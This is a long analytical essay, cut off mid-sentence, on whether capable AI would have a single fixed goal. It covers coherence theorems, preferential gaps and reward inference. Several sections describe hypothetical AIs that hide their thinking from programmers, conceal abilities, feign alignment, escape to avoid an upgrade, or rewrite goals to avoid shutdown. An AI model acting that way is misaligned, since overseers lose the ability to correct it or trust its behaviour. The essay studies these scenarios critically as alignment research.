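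Selection can't determine which pattern emerges either if they all score equally well, just as reward couldn't distinguish "red" from "door". The result then depends on something else, such as which patterns existed before the rewards began, or which are easiest for training to reach. A single drive towards reward might have an advantage if it were a simple way to produce good behaviour across thousands of tasks. But a machine with that drive would still have to learn how to do each task. If it needs nearly all the same specific skills and habits anyway, the drive simplifies little, and a kludge may be just as easy to learn.

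The model in the follow-up has a larger gap, because it leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its motives. Its author thinks such reflection might turn out to be the dominant influence on them. Much of what motivates people today comes from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors. AIs that share memories, keep learning in use and communicate with one another could also acquire motives that no training process scored.

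## Whether a capable system would have one fixed goal at the top

The paperclip maximiser has one goal. Its planner scores every plan with the same function, whether the plan concerns wire, electricity or the owner's lawyers, and the function never changes. A machine with a dozen narrow aims could do as well in training as a machine with one. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why so many people expect advanced AI to have a single fixed goal.

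### A goal around all the abilities

Nostalgebraist describes the design as a wrapper directed at a fixed terminal goal, a goal the machine pursues for its own sake. The wrapper is the machine's outermost loop, which selects which of the abilities inside it to use at any moment and for what purpose.

If a machine with one fixed top-level goal plays chess, it uses a chess routine that searches for moves and aims to win. That routine explains why the machine plays well, since the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is no help in deciding where to move a knight. The top-level goal only explains why the machine plays at all, perhaps because the prize money would buy wire. The same is true of broader abilities, such as proving theorems or working out what somebody is thinking. The top-level goal controls the routines but they can't change it, so winning a thousand games never makes the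 machine care about chess. People, however, can come to care about something they started for another reason. Somebody who takes up chess to impress a colleague may still be playing thirty years after the colleague has moved away.

A machine that already has a wrapper has a reason to protect its goal, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. Nostalgebraist accepts this but points out that it doesn't explain why a wrapper would arise. Training rewards good performance, which comes from the routines.

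Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a general search procedure when situations vary a lot. Such a procedure can take a new target each time, so their model doesn't show that a capable system would have one fixed goal. An assistant might search for the fastest train for one user and for a rhyme for the next, without either target being a goal for the whole system.

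### How an unstable goal might settle

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) replied with what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, that goals start off unstable and some process then makes them more stable. The process could be an AI rewriting itself, or training that works through many candidate systems. On this view, systems with stable goals are better at steering the future, so they end up with more influence.

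This argument has some merit. If a project takes ten years and the system has a 20 per cent chance of changing its goal each year, it has only an 11 per cent chance of still wanting the result in the tenth year. Bensinger added that a system can want a stable goal without having one, because at every moment it would want to lock in whatever goal it had then.

Bensinger compares an agent whose goals change over time to several agents fighting over the same resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice would like to chain up the werewolf, brainwash it or cure herself. The two might also agree to merge into a single agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs, which is better for both than repeatedly undoing each other's work.

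The workshop's machine could be in the same position. Suppose its goal is to have paperclips by day and staples by night, and it has 10 kilograms of steel. It melts the paperclips into staples every evening and the staples back into paperclips every morning, losing a tenth of the remaining steel each time. After 20 changes, about 1.2 kilograms are left. Permanently setting aside 5 kilograms for each product would serve both goals better, though either goal would be served better still by having all 10.

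In the werewolf analogy, each side cares about what is in the room during the other's shift. If the day side only wanted to fill the day's orders and the night side only wanted to fill the night's, and each had its own wire, neither would gain anything by getting rid of the other. The analogy shows how a conflict between far-reaching goals might end, but it assumes that the system has such goals. Whether training gives systems aims that extend into the distant future, or only aims for the current task, is an empirical question.

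One commenter tried to settle the question by counting the process that changes a person's preferences as part of their utility function. A nine-year-old boy with no interest in girls will probably feel differently at fourteen, but by this definition his utility function stays the same throughout his life. This may simplify the mathematics, but it means that even a person who abandons every ideal they ever had has a fixed utility function. The paperclip maximiser is so hard to correct because it resists change, and the definition gives no reason to think that the boy would resist the change in his preferences.

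### Yudkowsky's account of the paperclips

Yudkowsky has described how he thinks a paperclip maximiser could come about. In his scenario, a company is training a research AI, perhaps just to obey orders safely. The AI consists of neural networks that act on a picture of the world built by other neural networks, so nobody can easily read its preferences. Some of its parts modify themselves. The company is also developing a safer version, but it is much less powerful.

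The AI sometimes misbehaves, and the staff patch the problems they can see but leave the ones they can't. Eventually it seems to behave well, but only because its model of people has become good enough to predict what they will reward and what they don't want to hear. The company makes the AI bigger, and it begins to plot. The programmers stop six visible attempts by the AI to hide its thinking, but miss a seventh. When somebody suggests slowing down, somebody else points out that China and Russia have already stolen the code.

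The AI then conceals some of its new abilities and builds a second agent, which improves itself more freely. At this point, in Yudkowsky's words, "undefined things happen", and the system ends up maximising a utility function over its model of the world. This function grew out of something originally about a reward counter on a chip. What scores highest on it might happen to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip.

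Yudkowsky offers this story as his best guess, and a guess with so many steps is unlikely to be right in detail. Researchers can test some of the steps in existing systems, such as whether a model behaves well because it is predicting its graders, and whether punishing visible plots teaches it to hide them. The step that turns the AI into a maximiser, which happens among the "undefined things", is harder to test. Yudkowsky assumes that such a system will converge on maximising expected utility. People usually support this claim with theorems about consistent choice, but the story doesn't explain how the convergence would happen.

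Without that step, the company still loses control of a deceptive and very capable AI. The AI just might not have one fixed goal.

### From many values to something simple

A stable goal could still be as complicated as everything a human cares about. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a case for expecting a much simpler goal. He was reconstructing Yudkowsky's view in terms that made sense to him, and said he was not claiming to endorse the argument.

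Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence consists largely of finding patterns. For example, somebody who recognises a cat in a photograph no longer has to remember every pixel. More intelligent agents should therefore represent the world in more compressed ways.

He then argues that the simplest goals are ones an agent can evaluate by adding up many small parts over a very large region. A goal limited to one room, such as "make as many squiggles as possible in this room", is more complex because the agent has to decide what belongs to the room, and there are many edge cases. Physics already defines the boundary of "everywhere that light from here could ever reach", so that region is simpler to specify. If an agent compresses its goals along with everything else as it becomes more intelligent, those goals should come to resemble filling space with some small pattern.

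Ngo argues that training may not prevent this, even though an AI that makes squiggles instead of doing its work will lose reward. A deceptively aligned AI, which behaves well in order to gain people's trust, will behave much the same whichever far-reaching goal it has. Engineers often use regularisation, which pushes a network towards simpler solutions. In a deceptive AI this could simplify the goal and leave the behaviour unchanged, so even an AI that started out aligned might slowly go wrong without anybody noticing.

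Ngo's human parallel is utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much welfare as possible. Some utilitarians define welfare by a list of good things, others by whether people's preferences are satisfied, and others by pleasure alone. The pleasure definition is the simplest and leaves out the most. Its extreme supporters talk about filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most happiness.

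The argument is weakest where it moves from compressing knowledge to compressing goals. An agent that finds a shorter way to store the rules of chess can still play the same game, but one that replaces "friendship, knowledge and pleasure" with "pleasure" has a different goal, and its old goal gave it a reason to avoid the change. Ngo acknowledges that he gives little attention to which representations get compressed. Many people also think about ethics all their lives without deciding that only pleasure matters. Researchers could measure whether regularisation simplifies goals if they could find the goals in the network.

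Ngo's argument doesn't require a single goal, and he has said that it works equally well for an AI with many. An AI that adds up several goals can behave as if it had only one. Suppose the workshop's day and night sides agree on a function that gives half a point for every paperclip and half a point for every staple. A paperclip takes a gram of steel and a staple a twentieth of a gram. Dividing the 10 kilograms of steel equally makes 5,000 paperclips and 100,000 staples, for 52,500 points. Using all the steel for staples makes 200,000, for 100,000 points, so the machine never makes another paperclip. To protect its share, the day side would have to insist on a fixed amount of steel, or on a function in which each extra staple is worth less than the one before.

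Yudkowsky expects small objects for much the same reason. If each object scores one point, the best use of matter is the smallest object that still counts. When asked for odds, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said this didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Shifting the odds by two orders of magnitude each way gives a range from about one in 300 to 97 in 100, so he commits to very little. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones.

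### Whether maximisers do better

Nostalgebraist doubted Bensinger's premise that stable optimisers are more powerful. As writers on AI safety often point out, an unchecked strong optimiser tends to make extreme choices that look excellent by its own measure and terrible by almost any other. Nostalgebraist couldn't see how to reconcile this with the expectation that designers, or an AI redesigning itself, would keep choosing to build such optimisers.

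Nostalgebraist took examples from ordinary work. One was gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, which nostalgebraist uses every day. Nobody runs it once and accepts the result. The new model may have learned its training examples too closely, or it may be ten times slower than the old one and hardly any better, so people look at the result, collect different data and start again. A sensible manager also wouldn't want staff who turn the project's aims into a formula and pursue it without asking anybody. And countries limit their rulers' power instead of just looking for a really good dictator.

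These examples show that fixed goals are often bad for whoever is choosing between systems. They don't refute Bensinger's point about influence, because keeping a goal fixed can greatly help a system achieve it. In the ten-year project, stability helps the system achieve its goal whether or not anyone else likes the result. Which effect matters more depends on who selects the systems. As long as engineers decide which systems to keep, they have strong reasons to reject an extreme optimiser if they recognise it as one.

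The people training such a system may not recognise it, though. A commenter replied that training covers only a limited range of situations. Making an optimiser behave well within that range is much easier than making it behave well everywhere, and may be easier than teaching a system all the separate habits the tasks would otherwise need. The optimiser's extreme choices would then appear only after training. This is a good answer to the claim that training would remove such a system, but it leaves open how often training would produce one, which only experiments can show.

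Nostalgebraist also argued that a capable AI would see the danger for itself. Few people would agree to become a superintelligent maximiser with no guarantee that their values would survive, and an AI at least as intelligent would face the same choice.

Another commenter thought the question should instead be whether the AI would build a maximiser if it had all the time and guarantees it needed. If it would, its caution only delays the result, and the values it carefully preserves will be its own, which may be bad for humans.

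An AI that expected engineers to replace it soon might choose a hasty rewrite over waiting, even if the rewrite had only a modest chance of preserving what it cares about. The paperclip maximiser in Miller and colleagues' story similarly changes its utility function so that its programmers won't switch it off. An AI could also lock in its goals only partly, by blocking the kinds of experience that would change them most. Nostalgebraist's argument makes it less likely that an AI would rush into a rigid goal as soon as it could, but it is much weaker as a forecast of where a very capable AI would eventually end up.

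### Fanatics and the risk of deletion

The blogger titotal argues that trial and error would weed out what he calls "fanatical" AIs, which maximise a fixed goal regardless of the consequences. His argument assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is difficult.

In titotal's example, an AI runs a factory that makes red paint and sometimes tries new methods at random. One day it cuts off a security guard's arm and finds that blood is a new source of red liquid. It does the same to several of the guard's colleagues, and then people delete it. An AI might get away with a little harm that nobody notices, and it would gain enormously if it defeated all of humanity. Any serious attack between those extremes gets the AI shut down, and titotal calls this range "deletion valley". A process that improves AIs in small steps will have trouble crossing the valley. He compares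 the result to dog breeding, in which people keep the animals that do as they are told.

He also imagines two AIs, Fred the fanatic and Charlie Chill. A busy shopkeeper asks each of them for the most appealing colour for a shopfront. After a few days, Charlie recommends light green. Fred spends a year on simulations and finds a shade that is 2 per cent better, which is not what the shopkeeper wants.

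The two AIs then learn that their next version will make blue paint. Charlie accepts the upgrade, but Fred would lose all the red paint he could have made. Suppose he has one chance in 10,000 of escaping, and would make a billion times as much red paint outside the factory as in it. Trying to escape is therefore worth 100,000 times as much to him as staying, even if the upgrade were cancelled. So he rebels, and people almost certainly catch him.

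This seems right for a fanatic that has to act immediately. But if Fred believed the engineers only change AIs that misbehave, he would do better to behave well and wait. Titotal replies that Fred can't imitate Charlie perfectly, because plotting uses time that Charlie spends on paint. This reply only works if the engineers can see the difference, and they may well miss it if plotting takes 1 per cent of Fred's computing time.

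The result also depends on what the surviving AIs have learned. Titotal expects them to have some principle such as "don't kill more than a certain number of people", which is simpler than the same principle with an exception for killing everybody. But the rule "don't do anything that gets you deleted" is just as simple, and it fits their experience equally well if every attack so far has failed. That rule would no longer restrain an AI that nobody could delete, so the result depends on how training generalises.

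Titotal's argument depends on people punishing the harm, and he gives several cases in which they might not. An army could reward an AI for killing more people. The head of a company could ignore an AI's crimes because the share price was rising. A worried safety researcher could use a well-behaved AI to build a maximiser with a supposedly safe goal.

### Many motives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Orthogonality*, a page in MIRI's online supplement to the book, replaces the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes. A person who needs to sell cubes to feed a family can work out how to make them efficiently, and won't stop just because cubes are boring. Another mind could make the same calculations and act on them directly, with no family to feed and no other purpose. This is an argument that such a mind is possible, and *Orthogonality*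 treats how easy it would be to create one as a separate question.

MIRI holds that gradient descent makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil. Bostrom had earlier claimed that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, than one with human-like values. The two claims are compatible, because a goal can be easy for a programmer to write down and still be an unlikely product of training. Ngo's argument is about a later stage, in which a complicated set of preferences becomes simpler, so complicated motives in today's models would not refute it.

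MIRI also expects the later stage to matter a great deal. According to its *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, small twists in a self-modifying AI's early thoughts could let odd preferences win out over all the others. MIRI compares this to people whose lives changed because of a thought they had on a Tuesday and might never have had on a Thursday. It adds that the AI is liable to remove any seeds of curiosity or kindness. The comparison supports the claim about odd preferences better than the claim about curiosity and kindness. If small accidents decide which preferences win, kindness could sometimes win too, so MIRI needs a further reason to think the odds are heavily against it.

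In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised the argument that training on many different tasks will teach an AI to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. One of their hidden assumptions, in his view, is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

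Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers have found something much more complicated than a single fixed goal. Models pick up a wide range of human-like motivations, or "personas", from their training text. Later training is believed to select among these more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the intended result. For instance, an assistant trained to ask before spending money might go on asking even when spending without permission would get the job done sooner.

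These empirical claims come from a company with an interest in the answer. They are evidence against a wrapper in current language models, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has spent a long time rewriting itself, which is the case Bensinger and MIRI care about most.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. A comment under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about the essay, defends him. The defence is fair for the paperclip story, which does have a single goal, and nostalgebraist had found the same assumption throughout the literature. But Ngo's argument allows for many goals, and one reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with sixteen things would wipe out humanity just as surely as an AI that wanted one. Showing that a model has many motives is therefore only partly reassuring, because it also matters how far the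 motives reach and how long they last.

Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry. He says that models develop many kinds of strange behaviour, and that some of it will be focused and persistent, especially as models become more coherent in order to complete longer tasks. Some of that behaviour could be destructive. A model that has read many stories about AIs rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel too. Another might take an argument about animal suffering to the conclusion that humanity should die out. A third might have a power-hungry personality and enjoy power for its own sake. He concludes that the risk is real, although first principles don't show that catastrophe is inevitable or even probable.

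*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay that responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, questions whether developers need to build AIs that pursue long-term goals extremely hard. It agrees that strange motives would be a serious problem in such an AI, but argues that an AI can be safe without having long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue that hard. The essay presents this as most reassuring for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research.

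Companies want AIs that can work on their own for weeks, but such an AI wouldn't necessarily have long-term goals. It could work on a project for six weeks and have no preference about what happens in the seventh. An AI that finishes every job in an hour could also use each one to move slightly closer to something it wants in ten years. Engineers therefore can't tell whether an AI has long-term goals by measuring only how long it can keep working.

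## Inferring an objective from behaviour

Someone who watches the workshop for a month and sees paperclips come out every day will probably conclude that the machine maximises paperclips. If she can't read its code, she can judge only from its behaviour. How much she can learn from that behaviour depends on what she means by "maximises" and what she already assumes about the machine.

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that would mislead an observer about its objective. It has a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera round and measures the colours in the image. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area and moves on. The program contains nothing else, but people watching the robot might decide that it exists to rid the world of blue objects, perhaps cancer cells marked with a blue dye,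 or terrorists in blue uniforms.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine that aimed to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector, but the robot shoots at the hologram instead, with no effect, every time it enters the room. If somebody covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot doesn't resist, and then shoots at yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence makes no difference, because the program never uses it. Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The people who ordered it may have wanted less blue in the world, but nothing in the program represents that aim.

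Wei Dai pointed out a weakness in the hologram test in the comments. He imagined a robot that behaves the same way but does have a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot also wastes its shots on the hologram, because its world model contains no projectors. An observer therefore can't tell from the wasted shots whether the robot has no goal or has a goal and a poor model of the world.

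She could learn more by changing the laser so that it turns its targets a deeper blue. Alexander's robot would keep firing, while a robot that aimed to reduce blue and learned from its results would stop. Dai's robot would also keep firing, because its predictions never change. The test can therefore reveal a goal only in a machine that can detect that its actions have stopped working.

### From choices to a utility function

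The usual mathematical basis for describing an agent as a maximiser is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives its four conditions:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
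- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

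An observer can work out this function from the machine's choices. Suppose she gives 0 paperclips a utility of 0 and 6,000 paperclips a utility of 1. She then offers the machine a choice between 1,000 paperclips for certain and a gamble that yields 6,000 or nothing. If it takes the gamble only when the chance of winning is above 20 per cent, the utility of 1,000 paperclips is 0.2. A machine that maximised the expected number of paperclips would already prefer the gamble at 20 per cent, because it yields 1,200 on average. So this machine isn't a paperclip maximiser in the strict sense, even if it always prefers more paperclips to fewer.

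The theorem doesn't show that any particular machine meets the conditions, or that a machine that meets them contains an evaluator. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the utility function as a compact way to write down an agent's choices. An observer would need 45 answers to list every choice between two of ten outcomes, but she can replace the list with ten numbers. The machine might produce the same choices by a quite different method. The theorem also doesn't limit which outcomes get the high numbers, so the highest could go to an empty room.

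### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah argued in 2018 that the description becomes empty if the outcomes are whole histories of what an agent has seen and done. Take any policy at all. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the next action, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, and any agent that ever acts differently scores less. The policy therefore maximises U.

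Suppose a fault in the workshop's machine makes its arm jerk to the left once a second. The machine maximises a function that gives one point for every jerk. This doesn't mean it will stockpile electricity so that it can keep jerking. If the arm falls off on Thursday, the machine has maximised a slightly different function, one that also gives a point for the arm falling off at that moment.

The construction fails if some other action would keep the machine running longer, because the machine could lose a point now and gain hundreds later. To fix this, a commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction suggested giving the machine 0 points forever once it departs from the policy.

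Shah was criticising the coherence argument, which starts from the claim that a very capable AI won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. According to the argument, such an AI will look like a maximiser of expected utility, and maximisers seek power and resist correction. Shah replied that the jerking arm also looks like a maximiser of expected utility, so the conclusion needs a further reason to think that the AI's utility function is about results in the world. He believes such reasons exist, for instance that people may want to build systems that pursue goals, but they don't come from the theorem.

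In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought Shah had missed that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model the system as a maximiser. Modelling the jerking arm this way is not useful, because its utility function only restates its policy, so nobody could use the function to predict the arm's next movement without already knowing that movement.

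Grace also argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Shah has since accepted that the coherence argument works for an agent that cares about reasonably simple things, but he said that anyone who starts from such an agent has already assumed that it is goal-directed.

Another objection was that training makes some utility functions unlikely. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. A trader can take three cents from it and leave it with the fruit it started with. In principle, the agent might have a utility function over histories that values such circular trades. But training that grades an agent by later results would penalise this behaviour, so a trained agent is unlikely to have such a function. This seems right as a prediction about trained systems, and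 it supplies the kind of reason that Shah said was missing. But an observer would get that reason from knowing how the engineers trained the machine, not from watching it.

An observer could allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world. Suppose a machine on a track is free to stay at either end, but always moves to the other. No ranking of the two ends explains both moves, so evidence can now refute the claim that the machine maximises some function of where it ends up. *A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a positive result for predictable worlds. If a policy's choices between states contain no cycles, an observer can order the states and number them so that the policy is optimal for those numbers. The proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. The restriction also excludes some sensible goals, such as that of a night watchman who walks back and forth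 all night, because no ranking of his locations explains his movements.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Thornley objects to an earlier step of the coherence argument. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain theorems show an agent must either behave like an expected utility maximiser or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none establishes this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results, about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

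Thornley doubts the completeness condition most. In his example, an agent must choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may still prefer neither, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Gaps appear to make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose the workshop's machine prefers 1,000 paperclips to 990, but has a gap between either amount and a crate of staples. Somebody offers to swap its 1,000 paperclips for the crate, and then to swap the crate for 990 paperclips. Its preferences allow both swaps, but if it accepts both, it ends up ten paperclips short. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

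Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. The machine has given up 1,000 paperclips, so it refuses the 990 and keeps the staples. It doesn't prefer the 990 paperclips to the staples, so the policy never makes it act against its preferences. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices.

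Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments, replied that the agent has no reason to follow this policy when the second offer arrives, because the 1,000 paperclips are no longer available and neither remaining option dominates the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that an agent with gaps could do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it committed to a more complete set, so capable agents would tend to fill their gaps. Thornley answered that they had considered only a short-sighted agent, which compares each offer with what it currently has. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also disputed their claim and presented theorems on how agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies.

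Thornley seems right that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not lose. Gustafsson's objection is about what the agent has reason to do, but engineers could build a machine that follows the policy whether or not it has a reason to. It is harder to say whether an AI that redesigned itself would keep its gaps.

Gaps in a machine's preferences make its objective harder to infer from its behaviour. A machine that has given up 1,000 paperclips for some staples keeps the staples when offered 990 paperclips, but it might have taken the 990 if it had never owned the 1,000. An observer who doesn't know what it turned down earlier could record two contradictory preferences where there are none. She can check for a gap by repeating the choice with one extra paperclip on offer, since an indifferent machine would then take the paperclips every time.

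Thornley holds that no utility function can represent an agent with gaps in its preferences, while Shah holds that every policy maximises some utility function. Both can be right, because Thornley's claim is about the agent's ranking of paperclips and staples, which leaves some pairs unranked, whereas Shah's function covers everything the agent sees and does, including the options it has turned down.

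### A maximiser of U and a minimiser of minus U

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that even if the observer established that the machine's choices are consistent and depend on paperclips, she still could not tell which utility function it uses. Their paper concerns AIs that infer people's wishes from their behaviour and have to distinguish those wishes from the mistakes people make in pursuing them.

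Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is a reward function, which plays the same role here as a utility function, and *p* is a planner, a rule that turns *R* into a policy. An observer tries to infer the pair from the policy. To make this as easy as possible, they assume that she already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Suppose the workshop's machine can either run as it is and make 1,000 paperclips, or repair the wire feed first and make an expected 5,000. It repairs the feed. Each row of the table gives a planner and a utility function that together would explain this choice.

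| Planner | Function | Running scores | Repairing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest score | Paperclips | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Takes the lowest score | Minus paperclips | −1,000 | −5,000 |
| Repairs whatever the scores are | 0 for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the highest score | 1 for whatever the machine does, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Longer observation would not help. For any planner *p*, Mindermann and Armstrong define an opposite planner −*p* by the rule −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If the opposite planner also gets the opposite function, the two minus signs cancel:

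−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The two pairs therefore produce the same policy, so the machine would make the same choice under either one in every situation it could face. A rise in the price of wire is enough to show that a machine makes paperclips only for the money, but no change in the workshop can show whether a machine maximises U or minimises −U.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate the pair. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the original. The explanations in the last two rows are among the simplest. Each pair generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and these two contain little else.

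They conjecture that, for people, the sensible explanation is more complicated than these empty ones, because it has to include the exact form of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much somebody will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to specify the size of each effect. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

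An assistant that got the sign wrong would work hard for the opposite of what a person wanted. In the workshop, the problem matters most to an engineer who wants to reuse a part. If she moves the function "minus paperclips" from a minimiser to an ordinary planner, the new machine will avoid paperclips, as in the earlier example of one evaluator in four machines. She doesn't need to choose between the four explanations just to predict what the present machine will do with a delivery of steel, because the prediction is the same under all of them.

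That last point assumes she knows the whole policy, but real observers see only a sample of it. A machine that has only learned to repair wire feeds and a machine that plans for paperclips may act the same for a year, then act differently when the workshop gets a 3D printer. More observation does help with this kind of doubt.

### Assumptions that break the tie

According to Mindermann and Armstrong, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and she can't deduce these from the behaviour itself. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants.

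Programs that infer rewards from behaviour commonly assume that the agent is rational with some random noise. The probability of an action is then proportional to

exp(*β* × expected utility of the action)

where *β* measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best action more and more often. A minimiser has a negative *β*, so the observer excludes the planner that takes the lowest score by insisting that *β* is positive.

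This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a calendar fault stops the machine from ever refilling the wire on Fridays. An observer who believes its errors are all random will conclude, after enough Fridays, that it values paperclips less on that day. She could correct her conclusion if she knew about the fault, but calling it a fault already assumes something about what the machine is for.

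If engineers wrote the machine by hand, she can also read the code to see whether the planner selects the highest or the lowest score, which settles the sign. A trained network may have no separate planner to read. She might then look at how the engineers trained it, although a system rewarded for paperclips can end up pursuing something else.

Asking the machine what its objective is would not show which of the four explanations in the table is correct, because its answer is one more piece of behaviour that all four would have to predict. People's reports about themselves aren't fully reliable either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models' choices face the same difficulty, because they have to assume that a choice reflects a preference.

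### A maximiser that comes to prefer ecosystems

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't make paperclips for ten years, think about ethics and switch to protecting ecosystems. Häggström's answer, which he repeats in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), was that such an AI had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal had been something like "make as many paperclips as possible until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that one".

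Like Bostrom, he expects a real paperclip maximiser to evaluate any change to its goal by its current goal, and so to keep that goal in most situations.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors lets evidence count against the claim that a particular machine is a paperclip maximiser, though it can look like a trick that protects the theory from any possible evidence. Häggström accepts that the switch to ecosystems refutes this claim. No observation could count against the claim that a paperclip maximiser will not give up paperclips for moral reasons, because that follows from the definition.

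Somebody could still insist that the machine had a fixed goal all along by rewriting that goal after every surprise. If the machine gave up ecosystems for chess, its goal would become "paperclips, then ecosystems, then chess". No behaviour could contradict such a claim, and it would predict the next change no better than Shah's function for the jerking arm. Häggström's description of the revised goal avoids this problem only if it includes a definite measure of worthiness, so that people can work out in advance which goals the machine would adopt.

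The reply also doesn't help before the switch. Suppose an observer thinks the machine is equally likely to pursue paperclips for ever or only until it finds a worthier goal. If it finds no such goal in its first 10,000 decisions, both hypotheses predict those decisions equally well. She therefore has no evidence about which is true, even though this difference might matter most to the people living nearby.

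Even a change of goal can be misleading evidence of an AI's original objective. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. It orders the prisoner to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the prisoner refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so a true paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal. Miller and colleagues' story of the machine that reforms to avoid being switched off works the same way. Häggström notes that an agent that follows functional decision theory might be an exception. This recent and disputed theory of rational choice is intended partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

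An observer who sees a machine stop pursuing paperclips needs to know what the machine expected to happen. She should expect a paperclip maximiser to stop if someone threatens to destroy paperclips unless it does. If the machine stopped after reading a book on ecology, however, that is strong evidence that it wasn't a paperclip maximiser.

Häggström treats an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. By this definition, a machine that maximises the number of paperclips and one that minimises the negative of that number have the same goal, and the sign is just a detail of how they work. The definition is sensible for a machine that rarely makes mistakes, but works less well for a clumsy one, because the observer must still decide which results the machine was acting to achieve and which were accidents.

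### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

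To calculate it, she first needs to know what somebody pursuing the function would do. A perfect agent would always take the best action, but she doesn't want to exclude clumsy ones. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision, these policies are the noisily rational ones, with one value of *β* for each level of success. The measure uses whichever of them best predicts the actual behaviour:

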